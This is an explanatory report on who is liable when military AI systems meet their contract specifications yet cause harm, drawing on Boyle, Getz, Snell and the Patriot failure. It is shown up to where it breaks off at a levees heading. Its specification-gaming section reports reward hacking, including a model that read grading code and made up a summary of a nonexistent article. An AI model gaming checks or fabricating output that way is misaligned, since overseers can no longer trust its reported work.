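# Who answers for harm when an AI system meets its contractual specification

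## What does it mean to build an AI system to a contract specification?

Armed forces buy AI systems under contracts that include a specification, which sets out what the delivered product must be or do. A company that delivers a product matching the specification has, in most respects, kept its promise. Responsibility is harder to settle when a matching product hurts someone. For example, the software may have passed its tests and been paid for, then failed months later in weather, or after a length of running time, that the contract didn't mention. United States law divides the resulting loss among the government, the company and the injured person, under rules developed in cases about dikes, dredging and helicopters long before governments bought trained models.

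In this report, the *buyer* is the government body that acquires the system, and the *builder* is the company that designs or supplies it. *Conformity* means that the product meets its specification. An *omitted condition* is a circumstance of real use, such as dust, snow or long running time, that the specification and its tests do not cover.

### From specification to acceptance

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under the quality assurance part of the rewritten *FAR Overhaul* text, the office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the inspections and tests, and the contracting officer, who acts for the government in the purchase, puts them into the contract. For commercial products, the government must generally rely on the seller's own quality system for testing before delivery. Other contracts reserve certain tests to the government because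 they need special equipment, and the regulation's examples include "unusual environmental tests" and simulated service. The regulation therefore allows for tests in unusual environments, but each contract determines whether to test for a particular one.

An acceptance test is one the product must pass before the buyer takes it. Acceptance is a legal act in which an authorized official assumes ownership for the government and thereby acknowledges that the goods meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. The buyer then loses many of its contract rights against the builder, but keeps some if there was fraud, a gross mistake amounting to fraud, or a latent defect. Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects*, a law firm's digest of decisions by the boards that hear contract disputes, gives the usual definition of a latent defect as one that existed at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection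 would not have found.

Every step in this sequence compares the product with the contract. The regulation grades departures from the contract by danger, and a "critical nonconformance" is one likely to create hazardous conditions for people who use or depend on the product. But a dangerous product can conform in every respect, and an inspector who compares it faithfully with the contract will then pass it. Under the rules on acceptance, an officer who wants to accept a product with a serious nonconformance must first weigh technical advice that the item "is safe to use and will perform its intended purpose." The rules have no matching step for a product that conforms. They do require the office administering the contract to report defects in the technical requirements themselves if it notices them.

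### Design and performance specifications

Specifications differ in how much they leave to the builder. A design specification fixes how to make the product, while a performance specification fixes a result and leaves the method open. In *Blinderman Construction*, a dispute over lighting that proved inadequate after installation, an administrative judge applied an older test under which a performance specification states what the buyer wants but gives no design for how to achieve it. The case reached the Federal Circuit, the federal appeals court for contract disputes, as *Blinderman Construction Company v. Department of the Army* (1988).

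Whether a specification is classed as design or performance can determine who pays for extra work, as it did in the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025). The Army Corps of Engineers hired Sheffield Korte, for about $21.4 million, to design and build a reserve center in Maryland. The company read the Corps' concept drawings as showing a centralized stormwater system, something like a single pond. It said local rules called for many small features spread over the site, and it asked for another $1.8 million to cover the change. The court refused, and the company also had to return $418,406 that the Corps had already paid. The drawings were only approximate, and the written specification told the company to design the system to local requirements. This left the builder "significant discretion," which made it a performance specification. If the Corps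 had required a pond and permitted nothing else, the law would have treated the Corps as warranting that a pond would be adequate. The opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts, but it applies a distinction that the Federal Circuit drew in the 1980s.

For an AI system, a design specification might fix the model's architecture, training images and software version, while a performance specification might fix only a score on a set of test images. Buyers of machine learning have an obvious reason to prefer the score, because a trained model's behavior results from data and optimization, and nobody can work it out from a description of the model's parts. But a score only measures performance on a particular set of test cases, so whoever chooses the cases also decides which conditions count.

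### What the parties owe each other, and what they owe an outsider

When an AI system that meets its specification injures someone, two separate disputes can follow. The buyer and builder may argue over who pays to repair or replace the system, or who absorbs its cost. Contract law governs that dispute, and the specification is its central document. The injured person has a different claim under tort law, which lets people sue for money when someone wrongfully harms them. An injured outsider did not sign the contract and has probably never seen the specification. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, identify at least two functions of tort law, which are to deter people from harming others and to compensate those who are hurt.

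Someone injured by a contractor's work may still be able to sue the contractor in tort without being a party to the contract. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. Fluor's duty to supervise the bomber came from its contract with the Army, and Hencely was not a party to that contract. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina tort law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that federal law did not displace his claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he complained of.

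This displacement is called *preemption*. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and the Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal law explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, in which courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure or purpose. The leading case on military equipment is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned the escape hatch of a Marine helicopter. It created the government contractor defense, which protects a builder that followed precise government-approved specifications and warned the government of their dangers.

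An injured person who sues the federal government instead faces *sovereign immunity*, the doctrine that private people cannot sue it without its consent. Congress gave broad consent to tort claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 but kept exceptions, including for discretionary decisions and combat in wartime. The injured person may therefore be unable to recover from the builder, because the government chose the design, or from the government, because that choice was discretionary.

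### A rounding error at Dhahran

A failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows how an omitted condition can make a trivial flaw fatal. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

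The Patriot's radar first searches the whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer calculates the patch of sky where the object should appear next, called the *range gate*. It then processes only what falls inside that patch. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a target. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system misses the object.

To place the gate the computer needs the target's velocity and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software then converted the count into a real number, in registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal, so the conversion lost a sliver each time: about 0.000000095 of a second per tick. An hour contains 36,000 ticks, which gives an error of 0.0034 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million, which gives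 0.34. Multiplying the error by the target's speed gives the distance by which the gate misses its center. GAO calculated the effect on a Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system stops tracking once the gate has shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had recorded a shift of 20 percent after eight hours, or 2.5 percentage points an hour, which puts the limit at about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100. By then the shift was roughly five times what the system could tolerate. (The distances in meters imply a missile speed of about 2,000 meters per second, somewhat more than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud.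 The ratio is unaffected, since a lower speed would shrink both distances alike.)

The Army had designed the Patriot for mobile defense in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, with the battery operating for only a few hours in one place before moving on. The clock error would not have mattered in that use. After three hours, the clock would be off by a hundredth of a second, and an aircraft at top design speed covers about seven meters in that time, less than the length of a fighter jet. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries sat in fixed positions and ran for days, against missiles two and a half times as fast. The longer running time and faster missiles moved the gate about a hundred times as far.

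The Army knew about the condition before the fatal attack. Its Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on February 11. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time, but they still wrote a correction and released it on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a duration. Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

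The case is limited as evidence about contracts. GAO investigated the software and the running time, and found that actual use differed from expected use. It did not examine the purchase contract or its acceptance tests, so it did not establish what each party had promised. The Army's own office was also maintaining the software by 1991, so the history is not simply one of a careless builder and an innocent buyer.

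### An invented example: the vehicle detector

In a hypothetical case, an army buys software that picks out vehicles in aerial images and labels each one by type. The contract requires the software to find 95 percent of the vehicles in a fixed set of images, all taken in clear weather. A vehicle counts as found when the software marks its position and labels it correctly. The software finds 960 of the 1,000 vehicles in the set, or 96 percent, so the army accepts it.

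Some months later the army uses the detector in blowing dust. The contract has no term about dust, and no image in the test set shows any. The detector labels a civilian bus as a military truck, a crew fires based on the label, and passengers are injured.

This performance specification sets a required score and leaves the builder free to reach it by any method. The detector conforms, but the army could have tested it on ten thousand more clear-weather images without learning anything about how it performs in dust. The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, so anyone with the Israeli figures could have worked out the 20-hour limit with simple arithmetic, although GAO found that Army officials did not use the data for that purpose. The detector's buyer can't make a similar calculation, because a trained image classifier's errors don't increase in such a predictable way from light haze to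 thick dust. The buyer has to test the system in dust or discover its limits by using it there.

### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The classic example is a boat in the computer game *CoastRunners*. The AI company OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

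*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an AI trained on a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the race but earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw a lesson from this example for all test design. The same scoring rule would probably have produced a boat that raced if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody can judge a reward function without also studying the environment where it will operate.

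Newer systems behave in similar ways. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. One setting resembles a careless acceptance test. The model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the model could see from the prompt that the grading code checked only whether each task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Explicit instructions not to exploit particular features of a setting reduced such behavior substantially but did not eliminate it.

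On the facts given so far, the vehicle detector is not a case of gaming. Its builder may have worked in good faith and never thought of dust, just as a reward designer can rely on assumptions about details that "simply never occurred to the designer," as Krakovna and colleagues put it. The case would be different if the builder had known about the dust, seen that only clear-weather images counted toward payment, and stopped work on everything else. The acceptance test cannot distinguish the two cases, because the detector scores 96 percent in both.

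## When does following the government's specification protect the builder?

A builder sued over a product that matched its contract can argue that it did what the government asked. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired Ross to redirect the Missouri River and make it easier to navigate. Ross built dikes where the contract called for them, and the river washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land, as expected. The Yearsleys agreed that the government had authorized and directed all of the work, and the Court held that Ross owed them nothing. A contractor acting as the government's agent could be liable for the harm only if it exceeded its authority or if the government had not validly given that authority.

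*GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026, reproduced by FindLaw) held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defense on the merits, not a right to avoid trial. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, under a federal contract. It made detainees clean the common areas without pay, threatening them with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement if they refused, and paid them $1 a day for other work. When a former detainee sued, GEO replied that the government had authorized and directed both policies. The trial judge found nothing in the contract that told GEO to adopt them. GEO tried to appeal before trial, arguing that *Yearsley* gave it a share of the government's immunity and so a right not to stand trial. All nine justices rejected the early appeal. Justice Kagan's majority opinion explains that a contractor with a valid *Yearsley* defense escapes liability because it acted lawfully,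 and that the government's immunity does not pass to its contractors. A contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument early must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal, which probably gives the injured person more leverage in settlement talks.

The rule in *Yearsley* fits a contractor that carried out someone else's plan. But builders of military equipment often help write the plan, as the helicopter maker Sikorsky did in the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

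### The escape hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine CH-53D helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, under Virginia tort law on two theories: that Sikorsky had caused the crash by badly repairing a device in the automatic flight controls, and that it had badly designed the escape hatch. The hatch opened outward, so water pressure would hold it shut once the helicopter was submerged, and other equipment obstructed the handle. The jury awarded $725,000 in a general verdict, without specifying which theory it accepted.

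The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected both theories. It said the father had not shown that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the malfunction. It also held that Sikorsky had satisfied a "military contractor defense" on the hatch claim, a defense it had recognized in another case that day.

The Supreme Court divided 5 to 4. No statute protected contractors from suits like this one, so Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, relied on federal common law, which is made by federal judges rather than by statute. Judges can use it to displace state law in a few areas of "uniquely federal interests," and the majority included military procurement among them, partly because builders' liability would affect what the government could buy and at what price. The majority also required a "significant conflict" between that federal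 interest and the state's tort law.

The majority found the conflict by looking at the government's own immunity. The discretionary-function exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act bars suits over officials' discretionary decisions, even when an official abused that discretion. Choosing a design for military equipment is a discretionary function, Scalia wrote, because it involves weighing technical, military and social considerations, including greater safety against greater combat effectiveness. If an officer had weighed those considerations and chosen an outward-opening hatch, nobody could sue the government over the choice. A jury that held Sikorsky liable for the same hatch would still be second-guessing the officer's decision.

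The Fourth Circuit had based the defense on the rule that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Scalia thought this rule was a poor fit because it would protect the maker of any standard equipment that hurt a soldier, even if no official had considered the equipment's design. It would also let civilians sue over the noise of fighter engines that the government had deliberately chosen. Under the majority's approach, the victim's identity doesn't matter, so a civilian bus passenger faces the same defense as a Marine.

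State law cannot hold the builder liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the builder warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the builder knew of and the government did not.

The first two requirements ensure that a government officer, and not only the builder, considered the feature in question. The third exists because a builder might otherwise keep quiet about a risk to avoid disrupting the contract.

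Boyle's father had asked for a stricter rule, which the Eleventh Circuit had adopted in an earlier case. A builder would escape liability only if it had played little or no part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks, described the alternatives it reasonably knew of, and received clear authorization to go ahead. Scalia conceded that this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule." But an official can make a policy judgment about a design whoever drew it, and the majority didn't want to discourage builders from helping with design. If the Court had adopted the stricter rule, an AI company that designed its own model could use the defense only if it disclosed the alternatives as well as the risks.

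The Court left open whether Sikorsky had met the test. A jury decides whether a builder has met it, unless the evidence is such that no reasonable jury could reject the defense. The justices could not tell whether the Fourth Circuit had reached that conclusion or had wrongly weighed the evidence itself. They vacated its judgment and sent the case back for clarification, adding that the judgment would stand if the Fourth Circuit had applied the proper standard.

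Many summaries of *Boyle* wrongly say that the Court found the manufacturer immune. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, writes that the Court ruled this way because the manufacturer had built the helicopter to government specifications. Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) reports that the Court "agreed" with the appeals court that the manufacturer could not be liable, but the Court agreed only about the test. These errors obscure the fact that *Boyle* contains no finding about how closely anyone in the government had looked at the hatch, so the decision gave later courts a test for approval without an example of what satisfies it.

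### The dissenters

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, first objected to the five-justice majority creating the defense itself. Members of Congress had introduced bills since 1979 to limit contractors' liability or reimburse them for it, but Congress had enacted no such defense. Brennan called *Yearsley* "a slender reed" on which to base one, because Ross, the contractor in that case, had followed the government's specifications, while Sikorsky had helped to write them. He added that the discretionary-function exception protects only the government, and that Sikorsky's lawyer had disclaimed any reliance on it at oral argument. Justice Stevens, dissenting separately, thought judges should ask whether a legislature was better placed to create an entirely new doctrine.

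Brennan also pointed out that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out to sea, Boyle's family could have sued under a federal statute, the Death on the High Seas Act. He argued that a state-law suit could hardly conflict with federal policy if federal law allowed a suit over the same accident a few miles away. The majority answered in a footnote that the result under that statute would not necessarily have been different, and several appeals courts had already applied the defense to claims under it.

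Critics still object that *Boyle* is judge-made law. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, reports that many critics have found the decision inconsistent with Scalia's usual dislike of doctrines with no basis in constitutional or statutory text.

Brennan also predicted that the defense would spread to any made-to-order product the government bought after previewing the plans, even the Postal Service's mail cars, and that it would apply no matter how blatant the defect was. He was at least partly right about the spread. Reed Smith's *Government Contracts Litigation Reporter* (2008) found that trial and appeals courts had extended the defense to nonmilitary products, although the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, limits it to military equipment. Brennan feared that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp"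 from an officer who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it, and appeals courts have since developed a rule against such approval.

### Approval must follow real review

The rule is clearest in the Ninth Circuit's *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc.* (1997). Three people died when a Marine UH-1N helicopter crashed, and their families blamed the main drive shaft and the mounts meant to keep it aligned. Government specialists had reviewed the specification line by line at long conferences, and a government representative had signed every drawing, which looked like overwhelming evidence of approval. The trial judge ruled for Bell without a trial.

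The Ninth Circuit reversed. The approved specification required only that the transmission sit on a "suitable vibration isolator," which left the design of the mounts to Bell. The Bell official who had attended all of the design meetings testified that nobody had discussed the mounts with the government. He later signed a declaration to the contrary, but the court held that this did not remove the factual dispute. The defense depended on whether an official had exercised judgment about the particular feature that failed, which a signature on a drawing does not establish. The court took this point from an earlier case about a diving hangar on a submarine, in which the Navy had approved the design but left the relevant safety features to the contractor. The court held in *Snell* only that Bell, which had the burden of proving the defense, had not proved it conclusively enough to avoid a jury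 trial, and left Bell's liability undecided.

The Ninth Circuit's *Getz v. The Boeing Co.* (2011) is an example of successful proof in a case that involved a computer. In February 2007 an Army MH-47E Chinook was carrying troops to Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan when it met snow, rain and ice. One of its two engines shut down and the helicopter crashed, killing eight servicemen and severely injuring fourteen. An Army investigation suggested that the engine's digital control system had shut down after an electrical anomaly in its onboard computer, which regulated the flow of fuel. A second investigation, conducted mainly by the manufacturers, suggested that the engine had taken in too much water and ice, and that an automatic relight feature, which restarts an engine after such a flameout, might have prevented the failure.

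The injured men and the families of the dead sued Boeing, which designed the airframe, Honeywell, which built the engines, and Goodrich, which was responsible for the control system. They also sued ATEC, the British company that had designed the computer's hardware and software. ATEC left the case early because the court had no jurisdiction over it, so it never had to defend the software on the merits. A federal rule lets American courts exercise jurisdiction over some foreign companies that lack sufficient ties to any one state, but only for claims under federal law. The claims against ATEC were state tort claims.

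Honeywell wrote the detailed engine specification, working from a general military one, and included the sentence "Continuous duty ignition capability is not provided." The Army's Aviation Engineering Directorate reviewed Honeywell's analyses and test plans and attended several formal design meetings. Its members stated under oath that the Army knew about automatic relight and had chosen to do without it. A builder could hardly have better evidence, because the omission was written in the specification and the buyer confirmed that it was deliberate.

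Goodrich had given the Army diagrams, fault-monitoring procedures and troubleshooting algorithms for the control system. Army engineers met regularly with the company and at one point refused to accept the specification until Goodrich dealt with their concerns. The families pointed to a clause that left "actual implementations" to the designer's discretion, and argued that the government could not have decided what it had delegated. The Ninth Circuit read the clause as letting Goodrich decide only how to carry out requirements the Army had already approved. It also made no difference that Britain's Royal Air Force already had a similar control system. The government may approve a design it did not create, though ordering a stock product by model number would not count as approval.

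The ruling on the control system is less convincing than the one on the ignition. The Army had specifically considered the absence of automatic relight, but nothing in the opinion shows that it had considered the electrical anomaly. The judges relied instead on how thoroughly the Army had reviewed the whole system. That is hard to reconcile with *Snell*'s focus on the particular feature. Perhaps they did so because the families' evidence did not tie the anomaly to any identifiable part of the design, which left the judges no narrower feature to consider. Anyone who sues over a failure in complex software could have the same problem.

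### Conformity means matching the approved design

*Getz* was also the first case in which the Ninth Circuit examined the conformity requirement in detail. Following other appeals courts, it asked whether the alleged defect existed independently of the design. An engine built exactly as drawn conforms even if the design is dangerous, but an engine with a cracked part that the drawings show as intact does not.

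The builders first pointed to years of joint development and testing. On delivery, Army officials inspected the components, ran test flights and signed a DD Form 250, the military's inspection and receiving report, certifying that the articles conformed "in all respects" to the applicable blueprints, specifications and standards. This evidence was sufficient because the families had no evidence of a hidden manufacturing flaw. The families had an email in which an Army officer complained that Boeing and Honeywell had never delivered a table of the computer's electrical inputs and outputs, which had been due under the contract since 1988. The court thought it speculative that the table would have revealed any departure from the approved design.

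The families also argued that the government had contracted for a helicopter that could stay in the air in the kind of weather this one met, and in which the failure of one engine would not endanger the other. The Chinook plainly fell short of this, but the Ninth Circuit held that missing a general performance goal does not defeat the defense. No government approves a specification that allows for crashes, so if such goals counted, every accident caused by a bad design would prove nonconformity and the defense would never protect anyone.

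The argument is logical, but its result is harsh. By the families' account, the buyer had expressly asked in the contract for a helicopter that could fly through bad weather, but the families could not enforce that request. The same court required specifications to do more than set a level of performance, so performance goals alone do not satisfy the approval requirement. A builder needs an approved design to use the defense, and once it has one, its failure to meet the buyer's broader goals no longer matters.

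### Known dangers

The third requirement covers only dangers that the builder actually knew about. In *Getz*, the Army already had a 1990 field manual stating that turbine engines sometimes flame out and that ice breaking loose at the inlet can be the cause. The families replied that the Army had never heard of an engine flaming out from water or ice. The Ninth Circuit said the builders had not heard of one either, and that evidence that they should have known was not enough.

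The same issue arose with the control computer. Other Chinooks had suffered engine anomalies before the crash, and the families said the builders should have told the government about them. But all of those helicopters were MH-47Es, which only the United States Army flew, so the Army necessarily knew about the anomalies. A builder does not have to tell the government what it already knows. Judging by the field manual, that knowledge can be fairly general.

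### Warnings to the people who use the product

State law may require a builder to warn the people who will use its product, such as the crew, even if it has already told the buyer about the danger. A builder sued for failing to warn them cannot win merely by showing that the government approved the design. It has to show that the government used its own discretion in approving specific warnings, that the builder provided those warnings, and that the builder told the government about any dangers it knew of and the government did not.

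The builders in *Getz* met this test easily because the Army was fully responsible for the operator's manual and had selected its warnings. The families argued that the defense should apply only if the government had prohibited further warnings or dictated the exact text. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, writing that "government discretion, rather than dictation, is the standard." That reading of *Boyle* is more generous to builders than the Supreme Court's in *Hencely*, which spoke of a government that "directed" the thing at issue. In *Snell*, by contrast, Bell had not shown that the government had considered what warnings should accompany the helicopter, so the court also overturned the ruling in Bell's favor on that claim.

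### The same defense between private firms

Private manufacturers have a related protection, the contract-specification defense, which comes from state tort law and does not depend on any federal interest. Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business* (2014), explains it as reasonable reliance. An average contractor cannot be expected to have the expertise to check every customer's design, so it is not liable for following a customer's specification unless the specification is obviously dangerous.

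In *Moon v. Winger Boss* (1980), a Nebraska case that Ausness describes, a worker caught his arm in the exposed sprocket and chain of a machine. His employer had supplied the specifications, which did not call for guards. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable if it had followed them, unless they were "obviously, patently, or glaringly dangerous." In *Bloemer v. Art Welding* (1994), hot water trapped in a three-story industrial tank burned two employees as they opened its access door to clean it. The manufacturer had built the tank precisely to their employer's plans, according to the opinion on Justia, and a Missouri appeals court ruled in its favor.

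*It's All in the Details*, a guide to the defense by the law firm MGC, lists New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin as states that reject it in strict liability cases. In those cases the plaintiff has to prove only that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer's control, not that the manufacturer was careless. MGC also advises manufacturers to show that they took no part in the design.

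That advice marks the largest difference from *Boyle*, which lets the builder write the whole specification if the government reviews it properly. A private manufacturer also loses its protection if it follows a glaringly dangerous drawing, while a military builder can keep it because the government may have accepted the danger for its own reasons. The military builder's only duty under the test is to disclose what it knows and the government doesn't. But it has to prove that an official considered the feature that failed, whereas the private defense does not require anyone at the customer's firm to have thought about the missing guard.

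### The vehicle detector under the three requirements

The hypothetical vehicle detector met its required score on clear-weather images, then mislabeled a civilian bus in blowing dust, and a crew fired on the bus. Koesters and Lemons, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* (2026), expect AI builders to find each of *Boyle*'s requirements harder to meet than other builders do. AI specifications usually describe functions, conformity is probabilistic, and the builder typically knows more than its customer about how the system fails.

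On the original facts, the detector's builder would probably lose on approval because the army set a score and left the method open. *Snell* found that kind of "minimal or very general" requirement insufficient. Real contracts can be even vaguer. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that the defense would cover the Army's IVAS headset, which overlays digital information on a soldier's view. According to a 2022 audit, user acceptance was the Army's only measure of whether the system was acceptable, but the product description didn't include a way to measure it.

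If army engineers had instead spent a year reviewing the detector's architecture and training data, and had approved a document stating that none of the training images were taken in dust, the builder would have something close to Honeywell's sentence about ignition. The case is harder if the engineers signed off on the full list of training images and nobody mentioned dust. A trained model has no separate component for dust the way a helicopter has a drive shaft, so a court would first have to decide which feature was relevant. If it was the training data's coverage of bad weather, the signature looks like the ones on Bell's drawings. If it was the training data as a whole, the year of review might be enough, as it was for Goodrich's control system.

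Once the builder had an approved design, conformity would be easier to prove. The builder could show that it delivered the version of the software the army had reviewed, and produce the signed acceptance form. The mislabeled bus would not prove that the product departed from the contract, because the contract tolerated errors on 5 percent of vehicles even in clear weather. A general hope that the detector would work in the field would count for as little as the Chinook's weather requirement did.

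Whether the builder had to warn the army depends on what the builder had learned. If its staff had tested the detector on dusty images and seen the score fall, they had to tell the army, unless the army already knew. If they had never run that test, they had no result to disclose, even if any careful company would have run it. The builder might also find a remark in an army manual that image classifiers do worse in poor visibility, and argue from *Getz* that the army already knew of the danger.

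Even if the defense failed, the passengers would still have to prove their case under ordinary tort law, for instance by showing that a reasonable builder would have tested the detector in dust before selling it to an army.

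## Who answers when the specification says nothing about the condition that caused the harm?

When a military contract omits the hazard that caused the harm, American courts usually protect the builder if the government approved the design that failed, and let the injured person sue if the builder chose it. Whether anyone foresaw the hazard, such as dust or snow, matters much less. Such omissions happen in several ways. Military engineers may approve a design in detail without thinking of a condition it will meet in service. They may ask only for a result, order a product the builder already sells, or give instructions so loose that the builder makes the important decisions. They may also leave warnings out of the contract.

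### An engine filter and reactive sand

On May 17, 2015, a Marine MV-22 Osprey tried to land at a training area on Oahu, Hawaii. Its rotors raised a cloud of sand that surrounded it for about 35 seconds. The crew climbed away, tried again and spent about 45 seconds in a second cloud. An engine failed as they climbed out, and the aircraft dropped from 110 feet. Lance Corporal Matthew Determan and another service member died. Marine Corps investigators concluded that sand and other particles had entered the engine's compressor and made the engine fail. According to Determan's parents, the sand was reactive, or corrosive, and ordinary sand would probably not have stopped the engine.

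The parents sued Boeing and Bell, which built the aircraft, and Eaton, which supplied blowers for its engine air particle separator. The separator removes sand and dust from air entering the engine. The Navy had approved a detailed specification and a top-level drawing of the aircraft, both of which included the separator's design. The parents argued that the builders had no defense because the Navy had not also approved the effects of reactive sand on the separator. A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed in *Determan v. The Boeing Company* (2019), holding that approval of the separator was enough because *Boyle* does not require a builder to get the government's consent for every possible defect or alternative design.

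The parents also had test data showing that a separator fell short of the Navy's efficiency requirement. The judges gave the data no weight because the tests involved a different separator under experimental conditions. The Navy's certification that this aircraft matched its design specifications proved conformity.

The ruling is weak precedent because the panel issued only a short memorandum. The facts are also less extreme than they first appear. According to the builders' evidence, Navy engineers knew that dust could stall a turbine engine. They chose a separator because barrier filters, which generally kept out more dust, reduced engine performance more. In April 2015, a month before the crash, the Navy added a warning to the flight manual that repeated landings in dust could make an engine fail. Officials had therefore weighed sand in general against performance, even if nobody had considered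 reactive sand. A court might hesitate longer to protect a builder if the reviewers had never thought about sand at all, although the panel's reasoning would protect that builder too.

This rule has a practical justification, because accidents often come from conditions nobody listed, and a builder would rarely be protected if it lost the defense whenever the government missed one. But the rule does not fit well with the purpose of the defense, which is to stop juries from second-guessing how an officer balanced safety against combat effectiveness. An officer who never considered reactive sand did not weigh its risks. The best reply is that the builders could not have satisfied a jury on this point without replacing the separator the Navy had approved.

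### Air conditioners and stock helicopters

The builder has a much weaker case when the contract specifies a result but not the method. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the required cooling. State law therefore applies, and an injured person can sue.

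Sikorsky had no such freedom with its helicopter, because its contract required the escape hatch shown in the specifications and the father argued that it should have built a different one. Justice Scalia contrasted this with an earlier case, *Miree v. DeKalb County*, in which the plaintiffs tried to enforce a duty the defendant had already accepted in its agreement with the government. The air conditioner contract falls between the two because it neither includes the safety duty nor conflicts with it.

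The example suggests testing whether the builder could have taken the missing precaution without breaching its contract. The Osprey's builders could not have changed the separator without the Navy's permission, but the builder of the vehicle detector could have added dusty images to its training data at any time, because the army had asked only for a score.

A builder can fail this test even if its product is exactly what the government ordered. Scalia imagined an officer who orders helicopters by model number, and the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outward. He wrote that the government has no significant interest in that hatch. A private customer could still sue over a carelessly designed helicopter even though "he got precisely what he ordered," and the government's order gives the builder no better defense.

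The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to insulation in *In re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* (1992). Sailors and shipyard workers had developed asbestosis or cancer after exposure to asbestos dust, and juries had awarded damages. The manufacturers Fibreboard and Owens-Illinois appealed. Both had sold the Navy the same insulation they sold to private industry. An Owens-Illinois executive listed oil companies, power plants and chemical plants among the main customers for its product, and testified that the Navy bought very little by comparison.

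The judges reasoned that no military judgment had shaped the insulation and that the manufacturers had built the cost of ordinary injury claims into their prices. The second reason counters one of the main arguments for the defense in *Boyle*, that builders will pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. A company that faces the same claims from all its customers has little reason to charge the Navy more.

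The Ninth Circuit also limited the *Boyle* defense to military equipment, which excluded ordinary insulation, but not every court shares that limit. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, a law-firm newsletter, lists the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits as having applied *Boyle* to civilian contracts. The law firm Goldberg Segalla describes a trial court that protected Metalclad, another supplier of asbestos insulation, after finding that the government had approved precise specifications for the insulation and already knew about the hazards of asbestos. A supplier of a common material may therefore win if it can prove that officials set the material's specifications or reviewed them closely.

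### Loose instructions at the New Orleans levees

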